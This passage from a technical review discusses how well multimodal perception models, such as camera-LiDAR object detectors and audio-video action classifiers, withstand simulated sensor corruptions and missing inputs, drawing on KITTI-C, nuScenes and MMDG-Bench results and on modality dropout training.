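| Motion blur | 81.12 | 83.22 | 83.56 |
| Gaussian noise in camera | 81.37 | 80.82 | 81.66 |
| Gaussian noise in LiDAR | 81.45 | 79.86 | 82.45 |
| Moving objects | 28.20 | 28.52 | 29.16 |
| Average of 20 corruptions | 73.65 | 76.39 | 77.01 |

The gains in snow, rain and fog are large, come with no loss on clean data, and account for 82% of the total improvement. Across the other 17 corruptions, the average gain from repairing both sensors is 0.7 points.

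The paper doesn't name the 12 kinds of corruption used in training, so the results on the 20 test corruptions may not show transfer to unseen ones. Judging by their names, only eight or nine of the 20 alter the camera image, and the training could have included all of those. If it included snow, the gain in snow is an ordinary result of training on the test corruption.

The results also don't establish that the gains transfer to higher severities. Severities 4 and 5 were outside the training range, but the published scores average all five levels. A gain of 20.14 points in snow could mean about 20 points at every level, or about 34 points at levels 1 to 3 and nothing at levels 4 and 5. Separate scores for each severity would distinguish these cases. The nuScenes tests don't provide evidence on this, because they used common corruptions only at severity 2, which was in the training range.

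One part of the table does allow a clear test of unseen corruptions. The camera repair trained only on corrupted images, so LiDAR corruptions were new to it. On the six LiDAR corruptions in KITTI-C, it lowered the score by an average of 0.45 points, with the largest loss under Gaussian noise. Similarly, a LiDAR repair trained by itself lowered the score by 1.5 points under Gaussian camera noise and by 2.0 under impulse noise, but raised it by 1.1 under motion blur. One possible reason for the losses is that each repair had learned to work with clean input from the other sensor. Training both repairs together, with the camera and LiDAR corrupted independently, removed these losses.

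The same camera repair design, trained for the older detector MVX-Net, improved results on five of the six LiDAR corruptions. But the average gain of 0.70 points was about the same as the gain on clean data (0.74), so it looks like a general improvement rather than extra robustness. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of less than a point could easily change in another. Still, neither detector shows real transfer from damage in one sensor to damage in the other.

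Training on damaged inputs did not help with missing ones either. On nuScenes, adding both repairs to MoME changed its score from 42.40 to 42.08 without LiDAR and from 63.20 to 63.23 with camera views dropped. The repairs did raise the score by 2.3 points when the LiDAR's field of view was narrowed. The paper describes the method as a way to use the remaining evidence, not to replace a missing sensor.

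### New corruptions in new settings

A deployed model may face a new fault and an unfamiliar setting at the same time. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, using a benchmark called MMDG-Bench. They trained 7,402 networks to compare nine training methods, including ordinary training, on tasks where the test setting differs from the training settings.

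One of the datasets, HAC, has video clips with sound in which humans, animals or cartoon characters perform seven actions. The researchers trained on two of these groups and tested on the third. They then blurred the test videos as if the camera were out of focus, added wind noise to the sound, or removed one input completely. With ordinary training, average accuracy fell as follows:

| Test condition | Accuracy | Loss in points |
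|---|---|---|
| Clean video and sound | 68.9% | – |
| Wind noise in the sound | 68.2% | 0.8 |
| Sound missing | 67.1% | 1.8 |
| Blurred video | 60.1% | 8.8 |
| Video missing | 28.5% | 40.4 |

Across all nine methods, blur lowered scores by 8 to 13 points, and losing the video lowered them by 37 to 44. The eight specialized methods were not clearly better than ordinary training. Under blur, four of them lost fewer points and four lost more.

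Dong and colleagues conclude that clean results do not reliably predict results under corruption. SimMMDG, for example, ranked second on clean clips and seventh on blurred ones. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between clean and blurred scores was weak (0.35), although the best and worst methods were the same in both. Some of the reshuffling under blur is probably chance, because only three points separated first place from last on clean clips, and scores varied by about one to two points between repeated runs. Either way, a small lead on clean data gives a developer little reason to expect robustness.

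In an appendix, the researchers tested modality dropout by retraining the ordinary model while randomly removing one input from some examples. Accuracy stayed at 68.9% with both inputs, but rose from 67.1% to 68.2% with video alone and from 28.5% to 32.7% with sound alone. The test group was always new to the model, so this is evidence that the benefit of dropout carries over to new settings, at least when the test removes inputs as the training did. The researchers didn't test the dropout version on blurred video or windy sound, so the study doesn't show whether dropout also protects against corruption.

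The gain with sound alone was small next to the 40-point loss because little of that loss was avoidable. A model trained on sound alone, with a stronger audio encoder, reached only 28.5%. The joint model did just as well without video, so nearly all of its loss came from missing information that the sound doesn't contain.

Noise did much more damage in another MMDG-Bench task, which identifies faults in electric motors from vibration and sound. The models were trained on recordings at one motor speed and tested at another. Gaussian noise reduced the accuracy of all nine methods to between 17% and 28%, while guessing among six equally common conditions would give 17%. For five of the methods, noise reduced accuracy more than losing either input did, but the comparison is unfair if the noise affected both inputs.

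On this task, MBCD, which combines modality dropout with several other techniques, lost the fewest points without vibration data (10) but the most without sound (47) and under noise (46). The loss under noise is weak evidence about dropout, because MBCD started with the highest clean score and ended near chance like most of the other methods. The loss without sound is more worrying, because it shows that a method that includes modality dropout can still depend heavily on one input.

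More varied training data often helped more than a better method. On kitchen videos, adding a second kitchen to the training data raised accuracy by 8.5 points with ordinary training, and switching to the best specialized method raised it by another 5.1. For the motors, training on three speeds instead of one added 27 points. This agrees with the finding from image classifiers that broad training transfers better. However, an extra kitchen or motor speed also adds more data, and the study doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

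### More failures than the training included

Some training recipes never remove more than one input, yet a shared fault can disable several. In the video model of Cheng and colleagues, for example, modality dropout removed at most one of three streams during training. It still helped when half of each stream was blank, adding 4.4 points, compared with 7.1 from training on blank seconds. By the formula above, 62% of the possible gain transferred, or about 56% after a rough allowance for the older loss function used in training on complete videos.

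In the MNIST experiment, ModDrop greatly reduced errors when three of a digit's four quarters were hidden, even though very few training digits were that incomplete. Training on digits with one or two hidden quarters must have helped, but the result also fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that rare examples can be enough. Including a few training examples with several failed inputs therefore seems an easy precaution, even if such failures are unlikely.

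Dropout is less useful when every input is damaged. ModDrop removed about 25% of the extra errors when at least one of the four quarters of an MNIST image was clean, but only 14% when all four were noisy. This is expected, because dropout trains a model to use intact inputs, and the second case had none.

### From simulated to real faults

Very little of this evidence involves real faults. The blur, noise, snow and crosstalk in these tests all came from software. HAC's cartoons and the different kitchens are real changes of setting, but they aren't sensor failures. CramNet's camera-radar tests included real fog and snow, but its training data did too, so those tests can't show transfer from simulation.

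Research on image classifiers is also inconclusive. Two studies from 2020, one led by Dan Hendrycks and the other by Rohan Taori, reached conflicting conclusions about whether robustness to simulated corruption carries over to real pictures. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because the studies used different simulated and real corruptions, and robustness may carry over only when the simulated corruptions are similar to the real ones.

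This explanation is plausible but untested on real corruptions. It suggests that a company that simulates fog for its detectors could check the simulation by recording real fog, passing both the real and the simulated data through the detector's encoders, and measuring how far apart the features are. For a common-cause fault, it should compare the camera and LiDAR features together, since pairing realistic images with unrealistic point clouds would still train the model on a combination that never occurs in practice. The company could then train on the simulated fog alone, keep all the real recordings for testing, and see whether a smaller distance goes with fewer missed cars.
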